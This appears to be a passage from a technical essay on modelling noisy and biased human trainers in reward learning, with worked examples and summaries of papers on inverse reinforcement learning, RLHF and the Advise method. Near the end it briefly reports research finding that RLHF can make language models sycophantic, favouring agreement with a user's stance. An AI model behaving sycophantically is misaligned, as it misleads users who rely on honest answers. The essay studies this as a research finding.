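The Boltzmann model entered machine learning largely through inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers an expert's reward function from the expert's actions. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir combine prior knowledge with these actions to obtain a probability distribution over reward functions. They use a Boltzmann distribution as the likelihood.

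Suppose there are two candidate reward functions. The first gives the four actions their usual values, and the second swaps Left and Right, so that Right is worth 10 and Left 6. An expert with β = 1 has a 52% chance of going Left under the first reward function and a 1% chance under the second, so seeing the expert go Left multiplies the odds in favor of the first by about 55. Seeing the expert go Up leaves the odds unchanged, since Up has a 47% chance under both.

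Several research groups reached the same distribution within a few years of each other for different reasons (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*). One influential version, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (Ziebart and colleagues, 2008), describes each path by counts of its features, such as pellets eaten or steps taken. Many probability distributions over paths would reproduce the expert's average counts, and the method selects the one with the highest entropy, or the most spread out. Under this distribution, a path's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward, which is a weighted sum of the counts. Finding this distribution is equivalent to choosing the weights that make the expert's paths most likely (lecture notes for *CSC2626 Imitation Learning for Robotics*). Because the number of paths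 grows exponentially with their length, Ziebart and colleagues compute how often the agent visits each state instead of listing the paths.

Jeon and colleagues apply the entropy principle to a single choice, starting from Herbert Simon's idea that people "satisfice", or settle for a good enough option. They model this as a trainer whose choices fall short of the best option by ε points on average. Of all the ways to choose with this average loss, the Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy, and each ε corresponds to exactly one β. In the four-action example, β = 1 gives an average loss of 0.085 points per choice, and random choice gives 3.5.

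A satisficing trainer need not follow the Boltzmann model, so Jeon and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the two are equivalent. A person who accepts anything worth more than 9 would choose evenly between Left and Up and never go Right. Another trainer could lose the same 0.085 points on average by picking Left 98.2% of the time and each of the other actions 0.6% of the time. This trainer makes far fewer mistakes than the Boltzmann model predicts, but goes Down more than 250 times as often. The entropy argument gives a designer a reason to assume the Boltzmann formula when they know only the trainer's average loss, but it is not evidence that people's errors follow that formula.

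### Other feedback as a choice

Jeon and colleagues also showed that the model can cover many kinds of feedback besides demonstrations and comparisons. It requires a set of options the person could have chosen from and a rule, which they call a grounding function, that maps each option to robot behaviour. The probability that the person chooses an option then depends on the reward of the corresponding behaviour. Their table applies the model to ten kinds of feedback.

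When a person switches a robot off, for example, the alternative was to do nothing. Switching it off corresponds to the robot's path so far followed by standing still, and doing nothing corresponds to the path it had planned. If standing still is worth 6 and the planned path 0, a person with β = 1 switches it off 99.8% of the time. An instruction such as "avoid the rug" corresponds to all the paths that avoid the rug, with equal probability, and its value is their average reward. The state of a room can also count as a choice. If the shortest way through a house crosses a carpet that is still pristine, the people who live there have probably been avoiding it, and the robot should too.

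The set of options is often a guess, and a wrong guess changes what the agent learns. Suppose a trainer demonstrates Right because Left and Up never came to mind. An agent that assumes the trainer considered all four actions gives this choice a 1% probability under the true values, so it shifts its belief sharply towards Right being the best. If the agent knew that the trainer was choosing only between Right and Down, it would have given Right a 99.8% probability. Kaufmann and colleagues cite work from 2021 in which the harm from such mistakes ranged from none to a great deal, depending on the kind of mistake.

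A designer also has to choose the number in the exponent. For longer stretches of behaviour, this is usually the total reward, but Kaufmann and colleagues describe a 2024 paper with three scenarios in which choices based on total reward do not determine the reward function. The paper proposes using regret instead, which adds up how far each action falls short of the best one available. For single actions in the same state, the two measures give identical predictions, because regret is then the gap between the action's value and the best available value, and the best value cancels. They can disagree about stretches that start in different places. For example, a stretch that begins beside several pellets can collect more reward than a flawless one that begins in an empty corner, even if the agent wastes a move.

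### Labels need a reference value

Labels do not fit the model as readily as comparisons do. The formula compares options with each other, but a label concerns a single action, so a designer has to add an assumption about what the trainer compares it with. If the trainer compares the action's value with a reference value τ and makes the usual Boltzmann errors, then

$$P(\text{"right"} \mid s, a) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(Q(s,a) - \tau)\big)$$

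Setting τ below the value of the best action gives more sensible labels than setting it equal to that value. If the two are equal, the best action only ties with the reference, so the trainer approves of it just half the time, however large β is, even though "right" is supposed to mean that the action is optimal. The table shows both versions at β = 1, next to the fixed-consistency model.

| Action | P("right"), τ = 10 | P("right"), τ = 8 | P("right"), C = 0.8 |
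|---|---|---|---|
| Left (10) | 50% | 88% | 80% |
| Up (9.9) | 47.5% | 87% | 20% |
| Right (6) | 1.8% | 12% | 20% |
| Down (0) | 0.005% | 0.03% | 20% |

With τ = 8, the Boltzmann trainer treats Left and Right much as a fixed-consistency trainer would, but the two differ on Up and Down. Under the Boltzmann model, Up is good enough to earn praise even though it is not optimal, and Down almost never earns any.

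The value-dependent labels described earlier all fit this formula. Jeon and colleagues set τ to the reward of the behaviour the trainer expected, and Kim and colleagues set it to zero. For the trainer who approves of Left 52.5% of the time, τ is the value of the best alternative action.

An agent can learn from such labels without knowing τ, as long as τ is constant. The log-odds of a "right" label are β(Q − τ), so τ cancels when the agent compares two actions. With τ = 8, the log-odds are 2 for Left and −2 for Right, and the difference of 4 is the true value gap.

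If τ rises as the trainer comes to expect more, the agent can rank the moves wrongly. Suppose it tries Right mostly at the start of training, when the trainer expects moves worth 0, and Left mostly at the end, when the trainer expects moves worth 10. The trainer approves of Right 99.8% of the time and of Left 50% of the time. An agent that pooled these labels under a single τ would infer that Right is worth 6 points more than Left, when it is worth 4 points less.

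### Near-ties

The previous section found that about five comparisons settle any pair if the trainer is correct 80% of the time regardless of the gap. Under the Boltzmann model, the trainer prefers Left to Up in only 52.5% of comparisons, which is 0.025 above an even split, and a single comparison has a standard deviation of about 0.5. The number needed for one-sided 95% confidence is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.4994}{0.02498}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}080$$

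For small gaps this is close to 10.8/(β × gap)², so halving the gap quadruples the number of comparisons. Separating Left from an action worth 9.9999 would take about a billion comparisons, but a single comparison of Left with Right gives the correct answer 98% of the time.

Labels are even less efficient when two actions are nearly tied. With τ = 8, the trainer approves of Left 88.1% of the time and of Up 87.0%, so the agent would need about 5,000 labels on each action to tell them apart with the same confidence. Comparing the two actions takes fewer answers because the trainer judges the difference directly.

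This ignorance does the agent little harm, because the gaps that take longest to detect are also the ones that matter least. Suppose an agent collects 25 comparisons of two actions and then follows the majority. For Left and Up, it picks the worse action 40% of the time and loses an average of 0.04 points per visit. A wider gap makes mistakes more serious but rarer. The average loss is greatest at a gap of about 0.3, where it reaches 0.07 points per visit.

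A gap that is hard to detect can still be large if the trainer is inaccurate. At β = 0.01, a gap of 10 is as hard to detect as a gap of 0.1 at β = 1, so detecting it also takes about 1,080 comparisons. An agent that goes Down in the meantime loses 10 points each time. Small losses can also add up if the agent faces the same near-tie hundreds of times.

The model may also overstate how much can be learned from repeated comparisons. It implies that the trainer favours the better option at least slightly, however small the gap, so enough comparisons will always reveal it. Benavoli and Azzimonti include a separate model for people who cannot discern small differences at all. If the gap between Left and Up is too small for the trainer to discern, the answers may contain no information about which is better, however many comparisons the trainer makes.

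### Several optimal actions and copies

If Up is worth exactly 10, Left and Up each have a share of 49.5%. With τ = 8, the trainer then labels each of them "right" 88% of the time. As data accumulates, the agent becomes more certain that the two are equal, which does not happen in the one-optimum form of Advise.

A tie does affect how much the agent learns from a choice. Ghosal and colleagues consider the case where β is very large. If the trainer chooses Left, that choice was nearly certain under a reward function that makes Left alone the best action, but had only a 50% chance under one that ties Left with Up. The choice therefore doubles the odds of the first reward function relative to the second. If the two actions are tied, the trainer will soon choose Up as well, which corrects the agent's estimate.

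The model makes implausible predictions when some options are nearly identical. McFadden illustrates this with a bicycle and a pony. Suppose people choose each half the time, and then a second bicycle is added that differs only in colour. By Luce's axiom, the odds between the pony and the first bicycle must stay even, so each of the three options gets a third. One would expect the pony to keep its half and the two bicycles to share the rest. McFadden credits the objection to the economist Gérard Debreu, who raised it in 1960.

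The same thing would happen to the trainer if the controls had two buttons for going Up. Left's share against Up would drop from 52.5% to 36%, although the second button adds nothing of value. This happens because the model draws a separate error for each button, which gives the trainer two chances to overrate Up. A real trainer who overrated Up would overrate both buttons together. Replacing the Gumbel errors with independent normal ones would not help, since McFadden shows that any formula that uses only average values and ignores how similar the options are has this defect.

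Demonstrations are especially exposed to the problem if the options are whole paths. Suppose going Left leads to one path worth 10, while going Up leads to two different paths, each worth 10. A softmax over paths gives each path a probability of one third, so it predicts that the expert will go Up two thirds of the time. A softmax over action values predicts an even split, because the best path after each action is worth 10. With enough poor paths, their combined probability can also exceed that of a good path. About 55 slightly different paths worth 6 have the same combined probability as one path worth 10.

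Economists have a repair. In *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location*, McFadden has to deal with many similar dwellings in the same community. The "nested logit" model groups similar options and lets their errors move together, with a similarity index ρ between 0 and 1. For one option on its own and two similar ones, all of equal value, the first has a share of

$$P(\text{first}) = \frac{1}{1 + 2^{\,1-\rho}}$$

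At ρ = 0 this is the ordinary softmax and the share is a third. It rises to 41% at ρ = 0.5 and approaches a half as ρ approaches 1, where the two similar options count as one. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a related model for robots, called LESS, in which the person first chooses a feature of paths and then chooses among the paths that have it. In its designers' experiments, LESS captured human feedback better than the standard Boltzmann model.

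In a comparison of two options, no third option can draw choices away from either, but similarity between the two can still make the model's predictions wrong. Suppose two clips are identical except that in one of them Pac-Man takes an extra step, which loses 1 point. At β = 1, the model predicts that the trainer prefers the shorter clip 73% of the time, the same rate as for two completely different clips whose scores differ by 1 point. A real trainer would probably pick the higher-scoring clip much more often when the clips are nearly identical, because any misjudgment of the shared part applies to both and cancels out.

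### Slips

If the trainer means to choose Left over Down but presses the wrong button, the Boltzmann model at β = 1 gives that answer a probability of about 0.000045, which lowers the log-likelihood of the true values by 10. A constant error rate of 20% gives the answer a probability of 0.2 and lowers the log-likelihood by only 1.6. Under the Boltzmann model, the reduction is roughly β times the value gap, so a slip is most damaging when the right answer is most obvious.

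Suppose an agent is comparing the true values with a rival theory in which Down is 0.1 points better than Left. One slip multiplies the odds in favour of the rival by about 11,600. Each correct answer afterwards roughly halves those odds, because the trainer would still choose Left 47.5% of the time if the rival theory were true. It therefore takes 13 correct answers to undo the slip, compared with one under a constant error rate of 20%.

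Slips also compress the estimated values. If the trainer chooses Left over Down 99 times out of 100, the value gap that makes these answers most likely is ln 99, or 4.6. Down then appears to be worth 5.4, nearly as much as Right. To estimate the true gap of 10, the agent would need to see just one slip in about 22,000 comparisons, and few people are that consistent. If the trainer slips 1% of the time, no estimated gap can exceed 4.6.

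A lower β makes slips less surprising, but it also changes the predictions for every other comparison. Ghosal and colleagues prove that after a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. At β = 0.1, the slip between Left and Down would lower the log-likelihood by only 1.3 units instead of 10, but the model would predict that the trainer prefers Left to Right just 60% of the time. If the trainer does so 98% of the time, no single β fits both the careful judgments and the occasional wrong button press. Choices alone also cannot show whether β is low or the gaps are small, since the formula contains only their product.

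How much a slip counts against the true values depends on the error distribution, which designers usually choose for convenience. Normal errors with the same spread as the Gumbel ones would give nearly the same predictions for small gaps, with Left beating Up 52.2% of the time and Right 98.6%. But they would make the slip between Left and Down about 2,600 times less likely, and that slip would lower the log-likelihood of the true values by 18 units. Kaufmann and colleagues also list a linear formula, popular in theoretical work, in which the probability of choosing the better option rises with the gap and reaches 100% at a gap of 1. Under that formula, a single slip between Left and Down would rule out the true values. Designers can limit the effect of slips by adding a lapse rate, the probability that the trainer answers at random regardless of the gap. With a lapse rate of 10%, no slip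 can lower the log-likelihood by more than about 3 units.

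## Systematically biased trainers: what theory and tests show

Both noise models treat errors as independent, so an agent can expect them to average out with enough feedback. Errors caused by a false belief do not average out. Suppose a trainer misunderstands the game in 20% of states, perhaps because they misread how the ghost moves. They get every label in those states wrong and every label in the other 80% right.

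### Five identical labels

An engineer who checked a large sample of this trainer's labels would find 80% of them correct and set C to 0.8. The agent then goes Right five times in one state, and the trainer approves each time. If Advise treats each action separately, each approval multiplies the odds that Right is optimal by four. Five approvals therefore raise even odds to 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1.

The true odds that the labels are correct are 4 to 1. The trainer either understands this state and gives five correct labels or misunderstands it and gives five wrong ones, so the last four labels add no information to the first. Across 1,000 such states, the agent would be wrong about 200 times, although its own estimate would be about one error.

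The overconfidence also makes the mistake hard to correct. In the earlier example, experience of reward gave Right a share of 20%. Multiplying that share by 1,024 and rescaling raises it to 99.6%, so the agent almost never tries Left and is unlikely to discover that Left is worth 4 points more. With the correct factor of 4, Right would get 50%, and the agent would try the alternatives on half its visits.

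The labels themselves don't reveal that the errors are systematic. If the errors were independent, five labels on one action would all agree only 33% of the time. This trainer's labels always agree, but a perfect trainer's would too. An agent that estimated C from how often repeated labels agree would therefore put it close to 1 and trust the false beliefs even more.

Real trainers presumably make both kinds of error. Let b be the share of states that the trainer misunderstands, and e the probability of an independent slip on each label. After n "right" labels and no "wrong" ones, the odds that the action is optimal are

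$$\frac{(1-b)(1-e)^n + b\,e^n}{(1-b)\,e^n + b\,(1-e)^n}$$

With b = 0.1 and e = 0.125, 80% of labels are still correct. The odds are 4 to 1 after one label, 7.6 to 1 after two and about 9 to 1 after five. They can't exceed 9 to 1, because the limit is (1 − b)/b. With the same 80% accuracy, the limit is 4 to 1 if every error comes from a false belief, higher if some errors are slips, and absent if all of them are.

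An agent that assumes the Boltzmann model mistakes a trainer's repeated choices for a large value gap. Suppose the trainer compares Left with Right, believes Right is better and picks it every time. At β = 1, the gap in Right's favour must be at least 1.9 points for five such choices in a row to have a 50% chance or better. For 20 choices it must be 3.3 points, and for 100 choices 5 points. The estimate keeps growing even if the trainer thinks Right is only slightly better, because the agent infers the size of the gap from how rarely the trainer picks Left. A lower β makes each choice weaker evidence, but it also makes the inferred gap larger. At β = 0.35, the gap needed for five identical choices to have a 50% chance is about 5.4 points.

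The agent can still learn the wrong values when the trainer's answers vary. If a trainer wrongly believes that Right is worth 10 and Left 6, and makes Boltzmann errors around those values, the agent learns those values. More comparisons only make its estimate of these false values more precise.

A trainer who is wrong most of the time, but whose errors are independent, is much easier to deal with than one who misunderstands a fifth of the states. At C = 0.2, five "right" labels give odds of 1,024 to 1 that the action is not optimal, so an agent that knows C learns as much from this trainer as from one with C = 0.8. Reversing all the labels from the trainer who misunderstands a fifth of the states would correct the labels in those states but make them wrong in the other four fifths, so the agent would have to know which states' labels to reverse.

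### Praise for progress

Some trainers give feedback that looks systematically wrong because they teach in stages. A reviewer of the 2013 paper by Griffith and colleagues gave the example of training a rat to pull a chain. The trainer first rewards the rat for getting near the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. The reviewer asked how Advise would handle an expert who deliberately stops rewarding the earlier steps.

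Some of this feedback does no harm, because Advise counts labels separately in each state. A rat on the far side of the cage still has to approach the chain, so the early praise for approaching remains correct. The old labels do harm in states where the old goal competes with the new one. Suppose the trainer has said "right" ten times to touching the chain, then praises only pulling. Advise ignores silence, so touching keeps its net count of 10. After five "right" labels for pulling, the feedback policy at C = 0.8 still favours touching by 1,024 to 1. The policy favours the two actions equally only after ten labels for pulling, and the rat has to pull the chain to get them. If the trainer said "wrong" to touching instead of staying silent, the counts would converge faster, but under a fixed C an outdated label never loses weight.

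Griffith and colleagues replied that in this case the labels guide exploration. The agent learns action values from reward at the same time, and those values should produce the right behaviour once the trainer's shaping feedback subsides. This is plausible if the agent pulls the chain often enough to learn its value. But ten unopposed labels favour touching by about a million to one, and the evidence from reward must outweigh that before the agent reliably changes its behaviour.

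### Why behaviour cannot separate values from bias

A trainer who keeps choosing Right may have a false belief about the game, or may want something the designers left out of the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot determine which is true. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into a policy and includes all of the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

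For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that maps the reward function to the policy. One such planner ignores the reward function and always outputs the observed policy. Every reward function is therefore compatible with everything the person does. Observing more behavior cannot rule any of them out, because this holds even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every state.

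Preferring simple explanations does not reliably rule out contrived planners. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the person's policy, and some absurd explanations add only a few lines of code to that. One is that the person wants nothing and acts by rote. Another is that the person is perfectly rational and wants only to perform whatever action they perform. A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it would also have to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is longer but do not prove it.

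Their result about opposite values is firmer. If a person's behaviour maximises R, it also fits someone who wants −R and plans as badly as possible. Negating both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of the program, so choosing the simplest explanation cannot distinguish a person's values from their negation.

The noise models contain a small version of this problem. If Advise treats each action separately, labels that fit C = 0.8 and one set of optimal actions fit C = 0.2 and the complementary set equally well. Likewise, choices that fit β = 1 and one set of values fit β = −1 and the negated values equally well. Designers remove the ambiguity by assuming that C is above 0.5 or that β is positive. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because observations of behaviour cannot establish them. They do not consider inferring values hopeless, because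 people regularly agree about what others want and where those others are being irrational, and so must share such assumptions.

### How wrong the model can be

Some assumption is unavoidable. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) analyzes how accurate it must be when an agent learns from unlimited demonstrations. The paper's lenient standard of success requires the inferred reward function to have the same optimal policies as the true one, and its strict standard also requires the inferred function to rank all other policies in the same order.

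Under the lenient standard, the Boltzmann model tolerates a wide range of errors, as long as the person takes every action some of the time and the optimal actions most often. For example, no β fits someone who goes Left 80% of the time and splits the rest evenly between Up, Right and Down, since Up is worth nearly as much as Left. An agent that assumes the Boltzmann model still learns that Left is best, but it also concludes that the other three actions are equally good, so it fails the strict standard. Under the strict standard, the model tolerates only a wrong value of β. A model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no errors under either standard.

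A person with a false belief fails even the lenient standard, which requires the right action to be the most frequent one in every state. In the states the belief affects, they take the wrong action most often, so being right in 80% of states is not enough. Given enough data, the Boltzmann model can therefore handle a very noisy person, but not a consistent person who is wrong about a few states.

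Skalse and Abate also show that the standard models fail if they assume the wrong discount factor, which sets how much future reward counts relative to immediate reward. They find this surprising because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. The models also fail if they make a wrong assumption about how actions change the state. However, both standards require an exact match, so even a slightly wrong reward function counts as a failure. Skalse and Abate expect that a nearly correct discount factor would give similar policies, but leave this to later work.

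Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask how far the inferred reward parameters can be from the true ones when the assumed model of the person is wrong. They measure the model's error using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model and the person's real behaviour. This divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as one becomes a worse description of the other.

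Their first theorem shows that, in any task with continuous actions and for any set of demonstrations, a person's behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model and still lead the agent to infer a badly wrong reward. The squared error exceeds half of the largest possible squared distance between two reward functions. The construction changes the person's behaviour only around the actions that appear in the data. In their example, the person becomes a billion times more likely to choose actions in a tiny interval around the observed one, but only under certain reward functions. The interval can be so narrow that the person's overall divergence from the assumed model stays small. Real biases are unlikely to depend on which actions appear in the data set.

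Their second theorem rules out such cases by assuming that the log-probability of each action is a smooth, strongly concave function of the reward parameters. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate has made someone prefer it to vanilla, raising it further must not switch them back. Under this assumption,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

where θ* is the true reward parameter, θ̃ is the inferred one, D is the average divergence over the states the person visits, and c measures how strongly concave the function is. A better model of the person therefore gives a tighter guarantee on the reward.

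The guarantee can still be very loose. For a person who is too focused on immediate reward, Hong and colleagues bound D using the difference between the person's discount factor and the assumed one. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed factor of 0.99 and a true factor of 0.9, the bound is 720, which is too large to be useful. D is not small for strong false beliefs either. At β = 1, the Boltzmann model gives Right a probability of about 1%, so a person who always goes Right contributes a divergence of 4.7 in that state, compared with 0.65 for one who always goes Left.

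Their experiments are more encouraging. In three small grid worlds, simulated people chose between a distant goal and a nearer, smaller reward, with lava in the way and a 30% chance of moving in an unintended direction. Some underestimated this chance and others were short-sighted. As the bias grew, the error in the inferred reward rose less than proportionally to the divergence. The same was true in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, for simulated players who misjudged their engines or were still learning.

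Hong and colleagues then collected Lunar Lander games from 10 people, who tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a program to imitate these players and gradually shifted the assumed model of the player from near-optimal play towards the imitation. The inferred reward became more accurate as the model did, with no sign that a small error in the model caused a large error in the reward. This is good evidence against sudden failures in simple tasks, but the unknown reward in each task was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, which left few ways to mistake a bias for an unusual preference.

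### Learning the bias instead of assuming it

If the agent could learn how a person's planning goes wrong, it would not need an accurate model in advance. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this with 12 simulated demonstrators in grid worlds of 14 by 14 squares, with rewards or penalties on seven squares. The demonstrators used six kinds of planning, each with and without Boltzmann noise. One kind was perfect, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident and one underconfident about where moves would lead, and two were tempted by nearby rewards in different ways.

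The program used a neural network as a stand-in for the demonstrator's planner. To get around the impossibility result, Shah and colleagues assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way in all the grid worlds, and added one of two further assumptions. In one version, they gave the program the rewards for 7,000 of 8,000 worlds. It learned the planner from those and then inferred the rewards in the remaining 1,000. In the other, they gave it no rewards but started it with a planner trained to imitate an optimal agent, and it then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. For comparison, the same network inferred rewards on the fixed assumption that the demonstrator either was optimal or followed the Boltzmann model.

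The table shows how much of the maximum reward an agent obtained by planning with the inferred rewards.

| Demonstrator | Assumed optimal | Assumed Boltzmann | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, no rewards known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% |
| Perfect | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% | 88.5% |
| Unbiased, with noise | 8.5% | 90.7% | 91.4% | 91.3% |
| Naive about temptation, with noise | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% |
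| Overconfident, with noise | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% | 86.3% |

Learning the planner was better on average than either fixed assumption, but the advantage depended on the bias. When the program was given some of the rewards, learning beat the better fixed assumption by more than 20 percentage points for the two noisy demonstrators subject to temptation, and by less than 5 for any other. When it was given none, the gain never exceeded 3 points. For the noisy overconfident demonstrator, learning from known rewards did worse than assuming the Boltzmann model. The Boltzmann assumption did worse with a perfect demonstrator than with a noisy one, which fits the earlier point that perfect consistency can mislead an agent designed for noise.

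Shah and colleagues were cautious about these results because the neural network is only an approximate planner. When they replaced it with a nearly exact planner that assumed optimal behaviour, the score for the perfect demonstrator rose to 98.1%. For the noiseless demonstrator who was naive about temptation, the nearly exact planner scored 96.1% despite its wrong assumption, compared with 91.1% for the learned planner with known rewards. They concluded that the network's inaccuracy outweighs the benefit of learning the bias, but their figures support this only for demonstrators without noise. When the naive demonstrator was noisy, the nearly exact planner scored 47.7%, about half the learned planner's score.

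One version started from a random planner instead of a near-optimal one. When it learned the planner and the rewards together, the resulting rewards earned only 2.6% of the maximum. Yet it predicted what the perfect demonstrator would do in new grid worlds more accurately than any other version, at 72.4%, compared with 63.6% when it started from a near-optimal planner. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead one to expect this result. A program can predict behaviour well and still be wrong about its purpose, so good predictions of a trainer's labels do not show that the agent has understood the trainer's values.

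A person's bias can help an agent learn about rewards if the agent knows the bias. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes a person near a hole who can pursue rewards of different sizes. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer learns nothing about the rewards. An optimist risks the hole to head for the larger reward, which reveals where it is. An agent that mistook the optimist for a rational person would draw the wrong conclusion from the same move.

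### Labelers' beliefs about the agent

People's labels can also depend on how capable they think the agent is. Driving along the edge of a cliff is the best route for a car that never makes a mistake but a terrible one for a car that sometimes swerves. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of the Boltzmann model in which labelers judge each action by how they believe the agent would continue, instead of assuming that it will act optimally.

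In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 0, and a risky one leads to a second decision where the agent can win or lose 10 points. A labeler who expects the agent to decide well prefers the risky action. If the agent wins only 30% of the time, the risky action is worth −4 on average, and training on that preference makes the agent lose points. The labeler repeats the error every time this choice comes up. A labeler who underrates a skilled agent can also do harm by steering it away from good opportunities. Under simplifying assumptions, including noiseless preferences between single actions, Dandekar and colleagues prove that the trained agent loses at most δ/(1 − γ) in expected reward, where δ is the error in the labeler's estimate of an action's value and γ is the discount factor.

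They tested the idea in a seven-by-seven grid world with a goal worth 200 points and cliffs worth −200. The agent made random moves at a fixed rate, and simulated labelers chose between paths based on what they believed that rate was. At true rates of 0, 0.3 and 0.5, agents did best when the labelers' belief was correct, but some differences were small. At 0.3, for example, the average return was −3.7 with the correct belief and −4.1 when labelers assumed no random moves. At a rate of 0.1, labelers who wrongly assumed no random moves produced the better agent, with a return of 3.1 instead of 1.5. The correct belief made the most difference for an agent that made no random moves, whose return was 7.9 when labelers knew this and at most 3.5 when they did not.

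Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 participants to compare videos of a simulated self-driving car. First, some watched the car drive well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and some saw no video. All then compared 15 pairs of clips in which the car drove legally but either saved time or left more room for error. Those who had seen the crashes preferred the cautious clips more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and the group without a video did not differ significantly from either of the others. The analysis covered only 46 people per group, after attention checks and balancing, and only the answers they gave with extreme confidence.

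The experiment shows that a few minutes of video can shift preferences, but not how much harm such shifts do in practice. An agent that uses the ordinary Boltzmann model would interpret the labelers' extra caution as a dislike of fast driving. This caution is a bias under the definition of action value used here, which assumes optimal behaviour afterwards, but it leads to better results than the "correct" answer when the agent is clumsy. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling labelers about the agent's limitations or occasionally showing them its current behaviour.

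### When an agent can detect a bias

Recent work has looked for conditions under which an agent can find a bias without knowing it in advance. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who repeatedly chooses between options that either succeed or fail, and learns from the results. If two options succeed 80% and 40% of the time but the user overlooks half of all successes, the options appear to the user to succeed 40% and 20% of the time. This user behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose options succeed at those lower rates, so an observer who sees only the choices can only guess which user it is watching, however long it watches.

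The observer can do better with confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes. Biechy and colleagues let the observer make the user's favourite option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user switches to another option, while a biased user discounts the failures and stays. If the user starts out confident enough, the observer can tell the two apart with any desired accuracy after a finite number of forced failures. The same test can't detect the user who overlooks successes, because it produces only failures. Deliberately causing failures also harms the user, although Biechy and colleagues describe a milder version that leaves the user's choices free.

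Comparing labelers can also reveal bias. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, assume that each labeler's judgments depend on some features that should matter and some that should not, such as the length of an answer. They prove that an agent can recover the features that should matter if every labeler takes all of them into account and no irrelevant feature influences every labeler. For example, if one labeler relies on features 1 to 4 and another on features 3 to 5, only features 3 and 4 can be relevant. The proof also requires the labelers' judgments to be linear in the features and varied enough. Designers who already suspect a particular feature can measure it and remove its influence without comparing labelers.

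Comparing labelers doesn't reveal a bias they all share. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that an irrelevant feature all labelers rely on would look the same as one that matters. This is a realistic worry for language models. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that if labelers as a group favour answers that affirm a user's stance, the learned reward favours agreement.

Asking more trainers helps less when their misunderstandings overlap. Suppose five trainers each misunderstand 20% of states, and each labels Right once. If their misunderstandings are independent and all five say "right", the odds that Right is optimal are 1,024 to 1. If all five learned the game from the same faulty manual and misunderstand the same states, the odds are still 4 to 1, as they would be after one label.

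## Experiments with simulated trainers

A simulated trainer is a program that knows the correct answers and makes mistakes according to a rule the experimenter chose. Because the experimenter knows the rule, they can deliberately give the agent a wrong noise model and measure how much reward it loses. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) notes that researchers have mostly simulated comparisons, as in a 2017 study whose simulated trainer judged stretches of behaviour by their total true reward. Simulation cannot reveal how people err, because the experimenter chooses what errors the trainer makes.

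### Advise in Pac-Man and Frogger

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise in their small Pac-Man game and in Frogger, where a frog crosses a four-by-four grid with two moving cars and two water hazards. Before the experiments, a person marked the optimal action in every state. The simulated trainer passed on the correct label with probability C and sometimes gave no label. Each run lasted 300 episodes, or plays of the game, and the learning curves average 500 runs.

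The three rival methods turn each label into points. Reward Shaping adds the points to the game's reward. Action Biasing adds them to the action's estimated value, but only when the agent is choosing an action. Control Sharing sometimes picks the action with the most points from feedback. In all three, the influence of the labels grows as they arrive and then fades at a rate the designer sets.

The table shows how much each method gained over an agent without a trainer, as a fraction of the highest possible reward. In the ideal case, the trainer labels every action correctly. In the moderate case, it labels half the actions and C is 0.8.

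| Method | Pac-Man, ideal | Frogger, ideal | Pac-Man, moderate | Frogger, moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Action Biasing | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Reward Shaping | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Control Sharing | 0.34 | 0.07 | −0.18 | 0.01 |

Advise was clearly the best method with a perfect trainer. With a moderate trainer, it performed best in Frogger but worse than Action Biasing in Pac-Man. Griffith and colleagues think Action Biasing relied too heavily on the labels, which did no harm in Pac-Man because labels were frequent.

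They also tested two harder cases, but the column headings in their table don't match the parameters printed below them. The column headed "reduced consistency" lists correct labels on 10% of actions, and the one headed "reduced frequency" lists labels on every action with C = 0.55. The paper's text reverses these, and the scores fit the text. Under "reduced consistency", Control Sharing scored −2.87 in Pac-Man and Advise −0.01, as one would expect if C was 0.55 and Advise almost ignored the labels.

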